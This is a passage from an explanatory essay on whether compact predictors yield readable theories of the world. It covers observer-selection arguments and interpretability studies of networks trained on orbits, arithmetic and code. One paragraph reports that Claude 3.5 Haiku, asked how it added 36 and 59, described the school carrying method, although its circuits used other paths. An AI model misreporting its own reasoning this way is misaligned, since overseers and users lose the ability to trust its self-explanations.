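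The guarantee also requires observers to agree on how to divide the world into parts, and the right division can change from moment to moment. The front page of a news site covers different events every day. In the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, a small pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid, so no fixed set of cells makes it up. People follow such objects without effort. Ruthenis calls this ability "truesight" and says he understands it in concept but has not yet formalized it. Until someone does, the theory applies best to things that stay in one place, like a gas in a container.

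### Whether different learners settle on the same variables

Wentworth and Lorell believe that concepts converge in practice. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. A few examples can't single out one meaning from all the possible ones, so babies must already have divided the world into likely meanings, and these must match the ones adults use. Engineers can also merge parts of separately trained neural networks and get a network that works.

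Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents to be common ground for two reasons. A natural latent contains the least information that explains the connection between the parts, so a learner that can store or pass on only a little information has a reason to use it. It also contains all the information that every part repeats, so a learner that must cope with missing or faulty observations has a reason to track it. Both reasons are plausible, but they present them as intuitions and do not prove that any particular learner will behave this way.

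The evidence from babies is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that babies and adults have the same kind of brain. Comparing machines partly avoids this problem. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues checked whether different neural networks treat the same items as similar, and argued that more capable networks agree more, even when some learn from images and others from text. Wentworth and Lorell cite this as a sign that networks largely converge.

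But two networks could both represent a cat as more similar to a dog than to a truck without sharing any variables. The networks also learn from photographs that people chose to take and sentences that people chose to write, so they may partly be converging on how people divide up the world. A more demanding test would give learners raw measurements not selected for human interest, then check whether the learners arrived at the same variables and whether those variables met the two conditions for a natural latent.

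## Arguments that observers should expect a layered world

Simon's watchmaker parable explains why complex things form in layers, but only in a world that already has stable parts. In a post published on 26 September 2025, four days after *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis looked for a reason why any world with people in it should be like that. His arguments rely on observer selection, which means that observers can only find themselves in places where they can exist. For example, we shouldn't be surprised that our planet has liquid water, however rare such planets are, because nobody lives on the dry ones.

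Ruthenis offered these arguments tentatively and said they might contain errors. In making them, he adopted a proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark that every mathematical structure exists, but he used it mainly to organize his thinking. He expected that someone could restate the arguments as ordinary reasoning about which theories are likely before any evidence comes in. His main evidence is the success of science and of people's own world-models, so his case would hold even if all three arguments failed. But that evidence covers only the parts of the world that people already understand, and an argument from the existence of observers might also apply to the rest.

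### Whether layered histories are shorter

The first argument has two premises. One is that histories with shorter descriptions have more weight, as they do under the universal prior, so an observer is more likely to be in one of them. Anyone who doubts the universal prior can reject this premise. The other premise is that a history with simple laws at several scales has a shorter description than one without them.

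Ruthenis supports the second premise with his earlier point that the shortest description stores shared information only once. Suppose two thermometers hang in the same room. If each reading takes 10 bits and the two share 8 of them, writing both out takes 20 bits, but writing the shared part only once reduces the total to 12. The shared part is a higher-level variable, the temperature of the room, and it follows simple laws of its own. Ruthenis expects similar savings at larger scales, because chemistry, evolution and economics have laws too. The layers don't have to be perfect. When a government falls, the rules that described its behavior stop working and the description needs extra bits for the exception, but the rules still save bits overall if they held for long enough.

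He adds that a full description of the particles also determines what happens at every larger scale. If large-scale events happened at random, he reasons, recording them would take many bits, so the description of the particles would also have to be long.

A commenter replied that this doesn't work if the fundamental laws are very simple. The laws and the initial state already generate the whole history, including everything the two thermometers have in common, so a description of the higher levels only adds length. Ruthenis's point about wandering events also fails, because a short law such as Rule 30 can generate events that look random.

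Ruthenis tried several answers, including that structure appearing later might make the initial state easier to describe. If the early universe looked patternless, we could describe a later, more orderly state, give its date, and run the laws of physics backward. He then realized that this doesn't help, because the laws generate all the other states once we have a short description of any one. A history could have a single orderly moment, dissolve into chaos right afterward, and still have an equally short description. He agreed that the commenter was right and concluded that a preference for short descriptions could favor structure throughout a history only if something random interfered as each state led to the next.

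### A toy world with and without noise

The commenter had also wondered whether noise might make the argument work, since high-level structure survives noise better than fine detail does. We can test this with an example we made up. The world is a row of 100 cells that switch on or off over 1,000 steps, so a plain record of it takes 100,000 bits. The law takes 200 bits to write down, and the initial state is a patternless string of 100 bits.

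Without noise, the law and the initial state together take 300 bits, plus a few bits to specify when to stop. A higher-level summary can't shorten this. To reproduce the cells, we would still need their law and about 100 bits for the initial state, so the law for the summary would add to the total.

Now suppose that at every step each cell has a 1% chance of ending up in the opposite state from the one the law gives it, independently of the others. To describe the history, we also have to say which cells flipped and when. For each cell at each step, that takes on average

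−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.081 bits.

Over the whole history this comes to about 8,100 bits, so the description grows from 300 bits to about 8,400. A summary doesn't help here either, because the law already gives the exact probability of each cell's next state. The flips are independent, so they contain no pattern to summarize.

We can also compare a layered world of this kind with a scrambled one. In the layered world, the cells form 20 blocks of five, and at each step every cell takes the state that most cells in its block had. A block's majority can change only if noise flips at least three of its five cells in the same step, which happens about once in 100,000 steps. There is an 82% chance that no block changes in the entire history. In the scrambled world, the cells follow a rule like Rule 30, and the majority in each block keeps changing unpredictably. If each law takes 200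 bits to state, both worlds have descriptions of 300 bits without noise and about 8,400 with it, so a preference for short descriptions gives the layered world no advantage.

The layers would still matter a great deal to someone living in the layered world. An observer there who cares only about the 20 blocks can write down 20 bits and will probably never have to update them, but no short note would let an observer in the scrambled world predict the blocks. So Ruthenis is right that layered worlds are easier to live in and predict, but this doesn't make their full histories shorter.

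How much weight a kind of world has depends on the length of its law and initial state, because the effects of noise cancel out. Histories with less noise have shorter descriptions, since there are fewer flips to list, but there are also far fewer of them. At 1% noise there are about 2⁸¹⁰⁰ typical histories, each with a weight of about 2⁻⁸⁴⁰⁰, so together they have a weight of about 2⁻³⁰⁰. At 0.1% noise, each description is only about 1,400 bits long, but the total weight is about the same.

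### Randomness from limited precision

Ruthenis looked for a source of randomness in the initial state. Suppose the state of the world consists of numbers with infinitely many digits. If the world is chaotic, we have to specify more of these digits to reproduce a longer history. This happens, for example, in a world whose law doubles a number at every step and drops the whole-number part.

He then suggested that high-level events in the far future could specify those digits compactly. For a particular tree to grow a billion years from now, many details of the present have to be just right, so describing the tree might take fewer bits than listing those details. Histories that contain such structure throughout would then have the shortest descriptions. Ruthenis considered this reasoning preliminary, asked whether it had obvious errors, and offered the commenter $20 for the original objection.

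The doubling law partly supports the suggestion, because under it a regular future implies a simpler starting number. If the value stays above one half for 100 steps in a row, then 100 successive binary digits of the starting number are ones, which can be described in far fewer than 100 bits. But digits produced by a cipher would also have a short description, and the world would then look like noise at every scale. So a preference for simple digits favors futures that compress well, whether or not they have layers.

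Ruthenis later reported support from a paper on coarse-graining. This is almost certainly Ebtekar and Hutter's *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023), because his summary mentions a toy system called the multibaker map and a footnote about microscopic mixing, and both appear there. Ebtekar and Hutter divide a system's possible exact states into groups, for example by keeping only the first few digits of each particle's position and momentum. Daniel C explains the result in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*. The laws send every exact state to exactly one other, but states that start in the same group can end up in different groups. If a quarter of the states in group A go to group B, someone who knows only that the system is in group A should give B a probability of 25%. Deterministic laws therefore look random to anyone who sees only the groups.

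The multibaker map shows that this can happen even when the laws are reversible. It behaves like a walker with an endless row of sealed envelopes, each containing the result of a coin toss. At each step she opens the next envelope, moves left or right depending on the result, and adds the result to a pile. She could retrace all her steps using the pile. But someone who can see only where she is will see a random walk, even though all the randomness was in the envelopes from the start.

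Ebtekar and Hutter also prove a result that backs the commenter's original objection. Suppose a law is deterministic and reversible, and has no information in common with the initial state. Then, give or take a constant,

0 ≤ K(later state) − K(initial state) ≤ K(law).

Here the law includes the elapsed time, which adds little. Even if we measure time in the smallest unit physicists use, the Planck time, any duration up to the age of the universe takes fewer than 219 bits to write down. So a short law can't make a simple state much more complex, no matter how long it runs. Even a law that filled 12 gigabytes could raise a system's entropy by less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin. Melting a gram of ice raises it by about 1.2 joules per kelvin, more than a trillion times as much. The disorder that people see growing around them must therefore come from details that their description of the initial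 state leaves out.

This gives Ruthenis the randomness he was looking for, if real systems behave like the toy ones. Ebtekar and Hutter assume that a physical system's states can be grouped so that the probabilities depend only on the current group, and they leave open the problem of when this is approximately true. But randomness alone doesn't make layered histories shorter. In the multibaker map, the coin tosses in the envelopes are independent of the walker's position, just as the flips in the row of cells are independent of the blocks, so a higher-level summary doesn't shorten either history.

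The commenter pointed out that Ruthenis's theory now predicts that the endless digits of the initial state follow no simple pattern, a claim that is testable in principle. If a short program did generate them, an ideal search could work out the exact states from the coarse ones, and the resulting description would probably be shorter than any that went through higher levels. The prediction is awkward for Ruthenis because the universal prior gives more weight to an initial state with simple digits than to one with patternless digits.

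The commenter still found the theory unsatisfying, because under a prior of this kind it would be very surprising that the fundamental laws of physics are so simple. If histories have short descriptions mainly because of simple laws at larger scales, a complicated law for the particles would add little to the total length, and we would have no particular reason to expect one that fits on a page. Ruthenis could answer that every extra bit in the fundamental law still halves a history's weight, however long the rest of the description is. That is correct, but it explains why the fundamental law is simple without referring to higher levels, so it doesn't help show that the world has them.

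### Observers who forget details

The second argument compares observers who keep every detail of what they see with coarse observers, who discard most of it. Ruthenis explored this idea in an earlier post, *Are You More Real If You're Really Forgetful* (2024). He imagines two branches of the quantum world that differ by one photon in your room. In one branch, the photon hits your eye and you see a tiny red flash. While you remember the flash, you are in that branch. But if you forget it, and it leaves no other trace you will ever notice, your mind is in the same state in both branches. Ruthenis is inclined to say you then exist in both.

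If so, a forgetful observer draws weight from a whole collection of worlds that differ only in details. Such an observer can get by only if the details it forgets don't matter later. For example, a person can forget that a dog ran across the yard yesterday because the visit had no large effects. If every such visit changed the course of people's lives, forgetting would be disastrous. Ruthenis infers that observers should expect to live in a well-abstracting world.

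A commenter on the post objected with a story. A hundred copies of a man are in separate cells, and a guard tells one of them that he will be shot in the morning, then offers to erase his memory of the warning. The prisoner accepts, reasoning that he could then be any of the hundred and so has a 99% chance of surviving, but he is shot the next day. Ruthenis replied that erasing the memory would not improve anyone's chances, since one prisoner in a hundred dies either way. He was interested only in whether prisoners who differ in microscopic ways count as one observer.

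But the same reply weakens his own argument. Suppose there are 1,000 worlds that differ only in details, each with a weight of 1. A forgetful observer who spans all of them has a weight of 1,000. If the observer in each world remembered everything, there would instead be 1,000 separate observers, each with a weight of 1. The forgetful observer outweighs any single precise one, as Ruthenis says, but only because forgetting pools the weight the worlds already had. The precise observers have the same total weight, so people who wonder which kind of observer they are have no reason to favor the forgetful kind.

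Other commenters questioned whether weight should determine what observers expect. One thought that people could choose to value worlds that contain many versions of themselves, but that no theorem requires them to add up those versions when predicting what they will see. Another mentioned a similar argument that reaches the opposite conclusion, that more complex observers are more probable.

Ruthenis's second argument might still work if precise observers could not exist in worlds without layers. Then every observer, forgetful or not, would live in a layered world. But the argument would then depend entirely on a claim about what observers need to survive, which is the subject of his third argument.

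### Whether successful action requires a model

An agent is part of its world, so any model it carries must be far smaller than the world. Ruthenis argues that if a world's behavior can't be compressed even approximately, no agent inside it could model it, find its way around or survive. The argument assumes that agents can't succeed without a model of their surroundings. Several theorems are relevant to that assumption.

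The oldest argument is the good regulator theorem of 1970, by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady, such as a thermostat. They proved that the simplest of the best possible regulators always respond in the same way to the same state of the system. A thermostat that turns on the heater whenever the room is below 20°C does this. But this is a very loose sense of "model". A regulator that gives the same response to every state also counts as a model, although it contains no information about the system. The theorem also assumes that the regulator has direct access to the system's state, so it doesn't have to remember or predict anything.

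In 2021 Wentworth proposed a version that comes closer to what Ruthenis needs. His regulator has to condense its observations into a memory before it learns which task it faces. If the range of possible tasks is wide enough, the memory must contain all the information the observations gave about the system. A commenter on Ruthenis's arguments doubted that this applies to living things, since an animal doesn't have to be ready for every possible task.

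In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a stronger result about agents that can achieve many different goals. The agents can fully observe their environment, which has a finite number of states, and their goals may take many steps. If such an agent does reasonably well across all these goals, someone who studies only its choices can work out how likely each outcome of each action is.

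Suppose, for example, that pulling a lever releases food 70% of the time. We offer an agent a choice of two goals for its next 1,000 pulls, getting food at most k times or getting it more than k times, and repeat the offer with different values of k. An ideal agent always chooses the likelier goal, so it switches from one to the other when k is about 700. An agent that is at least half as likely to succeed as the ideal one must still switch within about seven pulls of 700. We can therefore infer the probability from its choices to within about one percentage point, so the agent must contain this information in some form. Longer goals and better agents make the estimate more accurate. But if an agent pursues only immediate goals, its choices may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

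This is good support for the premise that capable, flexible agents need models, but it implies nothing about what the models are like. Richens and colleagues recover a list of probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and result, and their theorem holds whether or not the list has any pattern. For example, an agent that could achieve any goal involving the panel of 1,000 lamps would have to contain all 4.1 million entries in the lamps' patternless tables, which would be a complete model of its world but not one that a person could understand.

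The theorem also applies only to agents with a wide range of goals, and most living things survive with a much narrower range. A bacterium finds sugar by checking whether there is more of it now than a few seconds ago. If there is, the bacterium keeps swimming in the same direction, and if not, it turns at random. This works in any world where sugar spreads smoothly from its source, however chaotic everything else is.

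The third argument does establish that living things need a world in which at least some events are predictable from a small amount of information, and most possible worlds are not like that. But the predictable events may be few, and they need not form a series of layers. The commenter who doubted Wentworth's theorem similarly argued that an agent in a chaotic world might exploit high-level patterns that barely resemble human concepts, and thought it would take a "magically good result" to prove anything strong enough for Ruthenis's purposes.

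### Schmidhuber's universes and Müller's observers

Other writers have tried to derive an orderly world from program length without asking what survival requires. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, imagines a Great Programmer who runs every possible program on one computer. The first program gets every second step, the second gets every second remaining step, and so on, so the computer eventually computes every moment of every computable universe.

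The program that computes all universes is very short. A program that computes only one universe, including all its noise, will usually be enormous, because it has to specify every random event. Schmidhuber concludes that it takes less information to compute all universes than to compute one. While looking for answers to the commenter, Ruthenis similarly suggested that a simple starting state might generate all the branches of the quantum world, and that the remaining bits would only be needed to locate our own branch. But anyone who wants to predict events in one universe or branch still needs those bits, so the shorter program doesn't help them.

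By the usual counting argument, nearly all of the Great Programmer's universes are patternless. To explain why ours is not, Schmidhuber weights the universes by the universal prior, which he calls the obvious candidate. But running all the programs doesn't favor this weighting over others. His programs use a three-symbol alphabet, so a random guess would produce a particular ten-symbol program about once in 59,049 attempts. That program gets less than one part in 2²⁹⁵²⁴ of the computer's time, however, because 29,524 shorter programs come before it. Weighting by computing time would thus favor short programs much more strongly. The existence of all the universes therefore doesn't determine how likely an observer is to be in any of them.

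Schmidhuber argues that, under the universal prior, a short program probably runs our universe, because the universe's history so far is regular enough for a short program to have produced it. This is a reason to expect the order to continue. Observer selection can't provide such a reason, because people's survival until now requires only that the world was orderly until now.

Schmidhuber also argues that a universe must be compressible to contain learners ("no learning without compressibility"), but he adds that regularity isn't enough. A universe whose entire history is an endless row of commas is as regular as possible, but nothing in it could learn. A world with observers must therefore be both compressible and rich enough to contain them. A layered world meets both conditions, but many other kinds of world might too.

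In 2020 the physicist Markus Müller proposed a theory that starts from the observer and assumes no external world. An observer's state at a given moment is a string of bits, and the only postulate is that the universal prior determines the actual chances of what the observer will experience next. Müller proves that observers will probably find themselves in what looks like an external world with simple, possibly probabilistic laws. Like Solomonoff's error bound, the proof relies on the fact that the universal prior gives every computable law some weight. In the theory, a regularity that has held for a long time is also likely to continue.

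Ruthenis and Schmidhuber both have to explain how an observer's chances depend on a collection of universes. Müller's theory avoids this difficulty because it starts with those chances and makes the universe a consequence of them. But Müller treats the universal prior, which Solomonoff proposed as a method of prediction, as a law of nature. Someone who doubts that the prior suits our world is unlikely to accept it as the reason the world exists.

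Both theories make short laws likely, but observers may not be able to discover them. Müller's observers could live in the cipher world, where they would see only noise.

### Order enough for life

Living things can depend on a regularity even if no one can understand it. Every cell needs its proteins to fold into the right shapes, so a protein with a given sequence must nearly always fold in the same way. For evolution to improve proteins, a small change in the sequence must also often have only a small effect on the shape. Organisms have relied on both facts for more than three billion years. Neither fact requires a short rule for getting from the sequence to the shape, and people have not found one.

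Evolution works by trial and error, so it could exploit protein folding without understanding it. It needs to find sequences that fold well, and the survivors' genes record them. An animal's brain can do something similar within one lifetime by strengthening habits that have worked. In both cases, the pattern has to be stable and common enough to reward sequences or habits that happen to match it, but it can be as complicated as the number of trials allows.

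A defender of Ruthenis could argue from more than survival. The people who wonder whether the world is understandable also have language, mathematics and computers, and they could not have built computers without understanding electricity. Anyone who can ask the question must therefore live in a world where some of the order is readable. This argument is fair, and it shows more than the argument from survival does, but it covers only the knowledge that the question depends on. People had computers for decades before anything could predict the shapes of most proteins, so being able to ask the question is no evidence that protein folding has a theory people could read.

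## What has been found inside predictors that work

Many of the predictors we already have came from a search, so looking for readable theories inside them is a way to test the discovery claim, that a search for compact, accurate predictors will find readable ones. Planetary motion makes a good first test because it has a short, readable law. If a search misses that law, the reason can't be that no readable law exists.

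### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The network read a long list of positions and learned to predict the next one. On systems it had never seen, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is. At 100 steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

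The researchers then tested whether the network relied on Newton's law of gravitation. A physicist who knows the law can work out the forces on a planet from a handful of examples, and a network that relies on the law should do the same. So they trained the network a little further to output forces, using 1% of the true forces on the planets of our solar system. Its predictions for the other 99% were poor.

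They repeated the test with thousands of systems and used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit the network's predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

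The test was fair in one respect, because it could detect Newton's law in a control experiment. The experiment used a very simple method, which was given the true masses, positions and velocities and guessed each force from the two most similar examples. Symbolic regression on those guesses recovered the law in all five samples.

The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but the planet's orbit hardly does. A network could therefore use Newton's law to predict every orbit without working out the planets' masses. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by revealing two forces from each test system. These are enough to work out any factor that stays constant within the system, but the network still failed.

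But the result is weaker evidence against the discovery claim than it seems. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. Kepler's laws, which describe motion along an ellipse, predict such data as well as Newton's law does and are just as readable. The extra generality of Newton's law helps only if the data also include things like tides, falling objects, and planets that disturb each other's orbits. This supports Ruthenis's decision to compress a large and varied body of data, since data that a narrower law explains completely give no reason to prefer a general one.

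The training process also didn't take program length into account. At 16 bits each, the network's parameters take up about 1.7 billion bits, while a few thousand bits of code are enough for either Kepler's laws or Newton's, plus a few numbers for each orbit. A search that preferred shorter programs would rank either one far above the network. It would therefore favor a readable program here, whereas in the leap-year example ranking by length favored the less readable one.

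### Ellipses and forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometers wide. The network started with a random code for every bin, so it had to learn from the data which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Because the network couldn't measure distances accurately, it couldn't compute a force that depends on distance.

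Liu and colleagues gave their own networks ordinary numbers instead. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, but adding noise to the positions during training largely fixed this. They then varied how many past positions each network was given. They used linear probes to find out what the networks had learned. A linear probe estimates a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's internal activity, and a score of 1 means the probe recovers the quantity perfectly.

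| Past positions the network can see | Score for forces | Score for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Two positions are enough for a method based on Newton's laws. If the time between observations is Δt, then to a good approximation

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends the path toward the sun. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1, the sun's pull at that distance is also 1, and Δt is 0.2. If the planet was at (0.9801, −0.1987) and is now at (1, 0), a straight line would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987). The sun's pull changes that to (0.9799, 0.1987), which is close to the true position, (0.9801, 0.1987).

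The method based on ellipses needs more positions. If r is the planet's distance from the sun and θ its direction, every ellipse with the sun at its focus satisfies

1/r = A + B cos θ + C sin θ

for some numbers A, B and C. Three positions determine these numbers, and further positions help average out errors. Liu and colleagues found that the networks with longer views made better long-range predictions, and attributed this to the ellipse's lower sensitivity to noise.

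A search that kept the most accurate predictor would therefore have kept the network that fits ellipses. To get the other network, the researchers limited its input to two positions, because they already knew that Newton's equations require only two. They argue that this limit reflects only a general assumption that the future depends on the recent past. But the number two also depended on their simulation, in which every star pulled equally hard. Vafa and colleagues used stars of different masses, and two positions would not be enough to work out how strongly a star pulls.

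The result is still mildly encouraging for Ruthenis, because in both cases the network's activity encoded quantities from a theory that people can understand.

### Information that a network holds but does not use

A probe can recover a quantity from a network's activity even when the network doesn't use that quantity to make predictions. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict the next state of a pendulum, and a probe recovered the pendulum's energy from its activity almost perfectly. They then replaced the part of the activity that encoded the energy with the value from a different state. If the network had been using the energy, its prediction should have shifted to match the new value. The correlation between the prediction's shift and the new value was −0.01, so the network was not using the energy.

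Liao and Cao also trained a new output to give the highest point of the swing, which depends on the energy. The same replacement changed this output almost exactly as expected, with a correlation of 0.97. In a simulated planetary system, the correlations were −0.02 for the next position and 0.39 for an output that required the energy.

Their test can miss a quantity that the network uses, as they acknowledge, because replacing one copy may have little effect if the network stores several. It is also unsurprising that the network ignored energy, since Newton's method predicts the next position without calculating it. But the experiment is a good reason for caution about Liu and colleagues' probes, which showed that forces were present in a network but not that the network used them. Someone who found a familiar quantity in a world-model could likewise explain the model's predictions by something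 that doesn't affect them.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tried to change what networks learn by training them to report a planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as well as its next position. Over five training runs, this reduced the average squared error in predicted positions from 0.86 to 0.14, in units of the squared distance from the Earth to the sun. The network didn't use its angular momentum output when predicting, so the extra task must have changed how it predicted positions. Training it to report a quantity that doesn't stay constant instead raised the average error to 2.02, although the error was lower than with angular momentum in two of the five runs.

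Christou and colleagues also tested how well the directions of the predicted forces agreed with the true ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means the two are at right angles. An ordinary network averaged 0.337 and the best of nine versions averaged 0.544. A direction that scores 0.544 is 57 degrees off. The version that was best at forces was not the best at predicting ordinary orbits. More than a year after the first study, researchers could improve the networks considerably by building physics into them, but better predictions still didn't guarantee better forces.

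### Searches that write formulas

Programs that search directly for formulas find the laws of planetary motion much more easily. Kepler's third law relates the time T that a planet takes to go round the sun to the size a of its orbit. With T in years and a in multiples of the Earth's distance from the sun, the law is T² = a³. For Jupiter, T is 11.86 and a is 5.203, so both sides are about 141. *Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a program that found this law from data on just 13 planets and dwarf planets.

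In *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026), a program found the formula for circular motion and Kepler's third law in separate steps, then combined them into the law of gravitation. This is close to what Ruthenis means by a chain of locally simple steps. *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) reports a search on the orbits of 308 asteroids. If r is an asteroid's distance from the sun, the search found that the rate at which r speeds up or slows down is

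k/r³ − μ/r².

The number μ describes the sun's pull and is the same for every asteroid, while k describes an asteroid's sideways motion and differs for each one. The search still selected the inverse-square law when tested on 31 asteroids it had not used for fitting.

These successes depended on people choosing the variables. The program that found Kepler's third law received two numbers for each body, T and a, and only had to relate them. Kepler had to work out that these were the right numbers to compare, using years of observations made from a moving Earth. Likewise, the program that found the law of gravitation received forces that the researchers had already calculated from Newton's second law. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) similarly compares a general network, which predicts orbits without revealing the law, with one designed to represent bodies and the forces between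 them, from which researchers can recover the law. It also warns that assumptions built in too rigidly can hide the effect a scientist hopes to find.

*JEPA-Anything* (2026) comes somewhat closer to discovery from unlabeled data. Its network learned from simulated positions and velocities, and frequencies in its internal activity varied as orbit size to the power of −1.4991, close to the −1.5 implied by Kepler's third law. But the researchers found this by comparing the frequencies with a law they already knew, and someone studying a new world-model wouldn't know which comparison to make.

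Language models can also propose formulas, but they may have memorized the famous ones. In 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues published LLM-SRBench, a set of 239 problems designed to prevent this. Some use a known formula rewritten in an unfamiliar form, and others add invented terms to a scientific model. The best system they tested found the right formula for 31.5% of the problems. Every problem was designed to have a short answer, so the failures reflect the limits of the systems' searches, not a lack of short formulas.

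### Asking for the shortest program

In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave language models sequences of numbers and asked for the shortest program that prints each one. Some sequences were real data from speech recordings, Wikipedia and human DNA, mostly 128 bytes long. They generated the others, which averaged 76 bytes, by combining simple operations such as counting upward, repeating and reversing.

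One example is a sequence of 74 bytes, or 592 bits. The standard compression program gzip can't shorten it. A language model's predictions reduce it to 416 bits, not counting the model itself. A readable program of six lines takes 320 bits, because it describes most of the sequence as numbers that go up in steps of three, one or five. But 181 of those bits, more than half the program, are a list of numbers with no known pattern, which the program just copies out.

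OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote programs that failed to print the right sequence for 40% of the real data, and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 failed for 78%. On the artificial data, Llama failed about two-thirds of the time and GPT-4o about half (Yoran and colleagues give both 45% and 55% for GPT-4o). A program that just listed the numbers would have counted as correct, so the models often couldn't even reproduce the data, let alone compress them.

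Both models date from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The failures on real data also reveal little about the world, because the sequences are so short. A 128-byte excerpt from Wikipedia is only 1,024 bits, and a program that compressed it using English grammar would need far more bits to state the grammar. Similarly, 128 bytes of speech can last less than a hundredth of a second. A regularity such as Balmer's formula saves bits only when it applies to enough data, so a fair test of Ruthenis's plan would need sequences millions of times longer.

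The failures on artificial data are more informative because short programs existed for those sequences and the models missed them. Yoran and colleagues also trained small models on a million artificial sequences paired with the programs that produced them. These models did better than the much larger ones on new artificial sequences, but still struggled with real ones. They had learned to combine operations like counting and reversing, which are the wrong building blocks for speech or DNA.

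*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) compares newer models with an ideal reasoner. The researchers ran every program up to a certain length in a small programming language and calculated exactly how each new example should change a prediction. Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, adjusted their predictions in roughly the right way and solved the easiest tasks, but on harder ones they needed far more examples than the ideal reasoner.

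### World-models written as code

Some researchers have had language models write whole world models as programs. In WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis described in 2024, an agent acts in a simple game, writes a Python program that explains what happened, and revises the program when a prediction fails. A person can read the program and see why it predicts that a door will open.

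PoE-World, a 2025 system by Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues, writes many small programs instead of one large one. In the video game Pong, for example, one program might predict that the ball keeps moving in a straight line, and another that it bounces off a paddle. The system raises each program's prediction to a power that reflects how reliable the program has been, then multiplies the results. It learned usable models of Pong and the harder game Montezuma's Revenge from short demonstrations.

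Of existing systems, these are the most similar to the world-model Ruthenis wants, and PoE-World produces parts that a person can read one at a time. But people designed the games from a few kinds of objects with simple rules. PoE-World also starts from a list of objects and their positions rather than from pixels, so it doesn't address the difficult problem of dividing raw data into objects.

Another explanation for the readable code is that language models learned to program from code people wrote for other people, so they tend to use meaningful names and familiar structures. A search that minimized only length would remove both. Using language models to write programs may therefore be a practical way to get readable ones, but it isn't evidence that short programs are readable by themselves.

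### How networks do arithmetic

Researchers have also taken apart networks that nobody designed to be readable. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. It had learned to treat the numbers as angles. Adding hours on a clock works the same way: a hand that turns nine hours and then five more ends up at two. The network combined several such clocks of different speeds, using the trigonometric formula

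cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Few people would write the addition program that this search found, but anyone who knows some trigonometry can understand it.

Large language models seem to use messier methods. Studies cited by Vafa and colleagues found "bags of heuristics" in networks that do arithmetic or play the board game Othello. In the 2024 arithmetic study, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found many neurons that each recognize a simple pattern in the numbers. One might respond when the answer lies within a certain range, and another when it is even. No single neuron determines the answer, but the neurons' combined output usually favors the right one.

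In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network roughly estimates the total, while another works out that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. If the estimate narrows the total to ten consecutive numbers, only one of them ends in 5, so the two paths together give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

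These findings don't clearly support either side. Each rule in the bag is easy to understand, so in a sense the network is made of readable parts. But the school method is far shorter than a long list of rules and works for numbers of any size, and the network didn't learn it. A likely reason is speed, since a language model can check many rules at once more easily than it can carry digits one after another. Its training also didn't directly reward short methods.

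Experiments with Othello show more clearly what a network learns from prediction alone. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the moves of 20 million games, and the networks nearly always predicted legal moves. When the researchers trained one of them further to output the board, it often produced a board with some pieces wrong but exactly the right set of legal moves. The network had kept what it needed to predict the next move and lost some of the other details. Those details would matter for other uses of the model, such as counting the pieces.

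### The price of readable circuits

If training doesn't favor readable networks, researchers can make it do so. In late 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all of their weights to be zero. Each weight sets the strength of one connection. In the sparsest networks only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace. For each of several small tasks, the researchers then removed every part of the network that the task didn't need.

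Python allows single or double quotation marks, so one task was to close quoted text with the same type of mark that opened it. The remaining circuit was small enough to describe in a paragraph. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, and another distinguishes single from double. Later in the network, an attention head, which copies information from earlier in the text, finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end, and the network outputs the matching mark. This simple explanation covers one part of the network, which learned the circuit in training.

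Sparse networks had circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. But Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary network of the same ability. Larger networks balanced ability and readability better, although the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. The tasks were also tiny. Any programmer could write a readable solution for closing a quotation mark, so finding one in the network leaves open whether harder skills have readable solutions too.

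### Sutton's lesson and Ruthenis's reply

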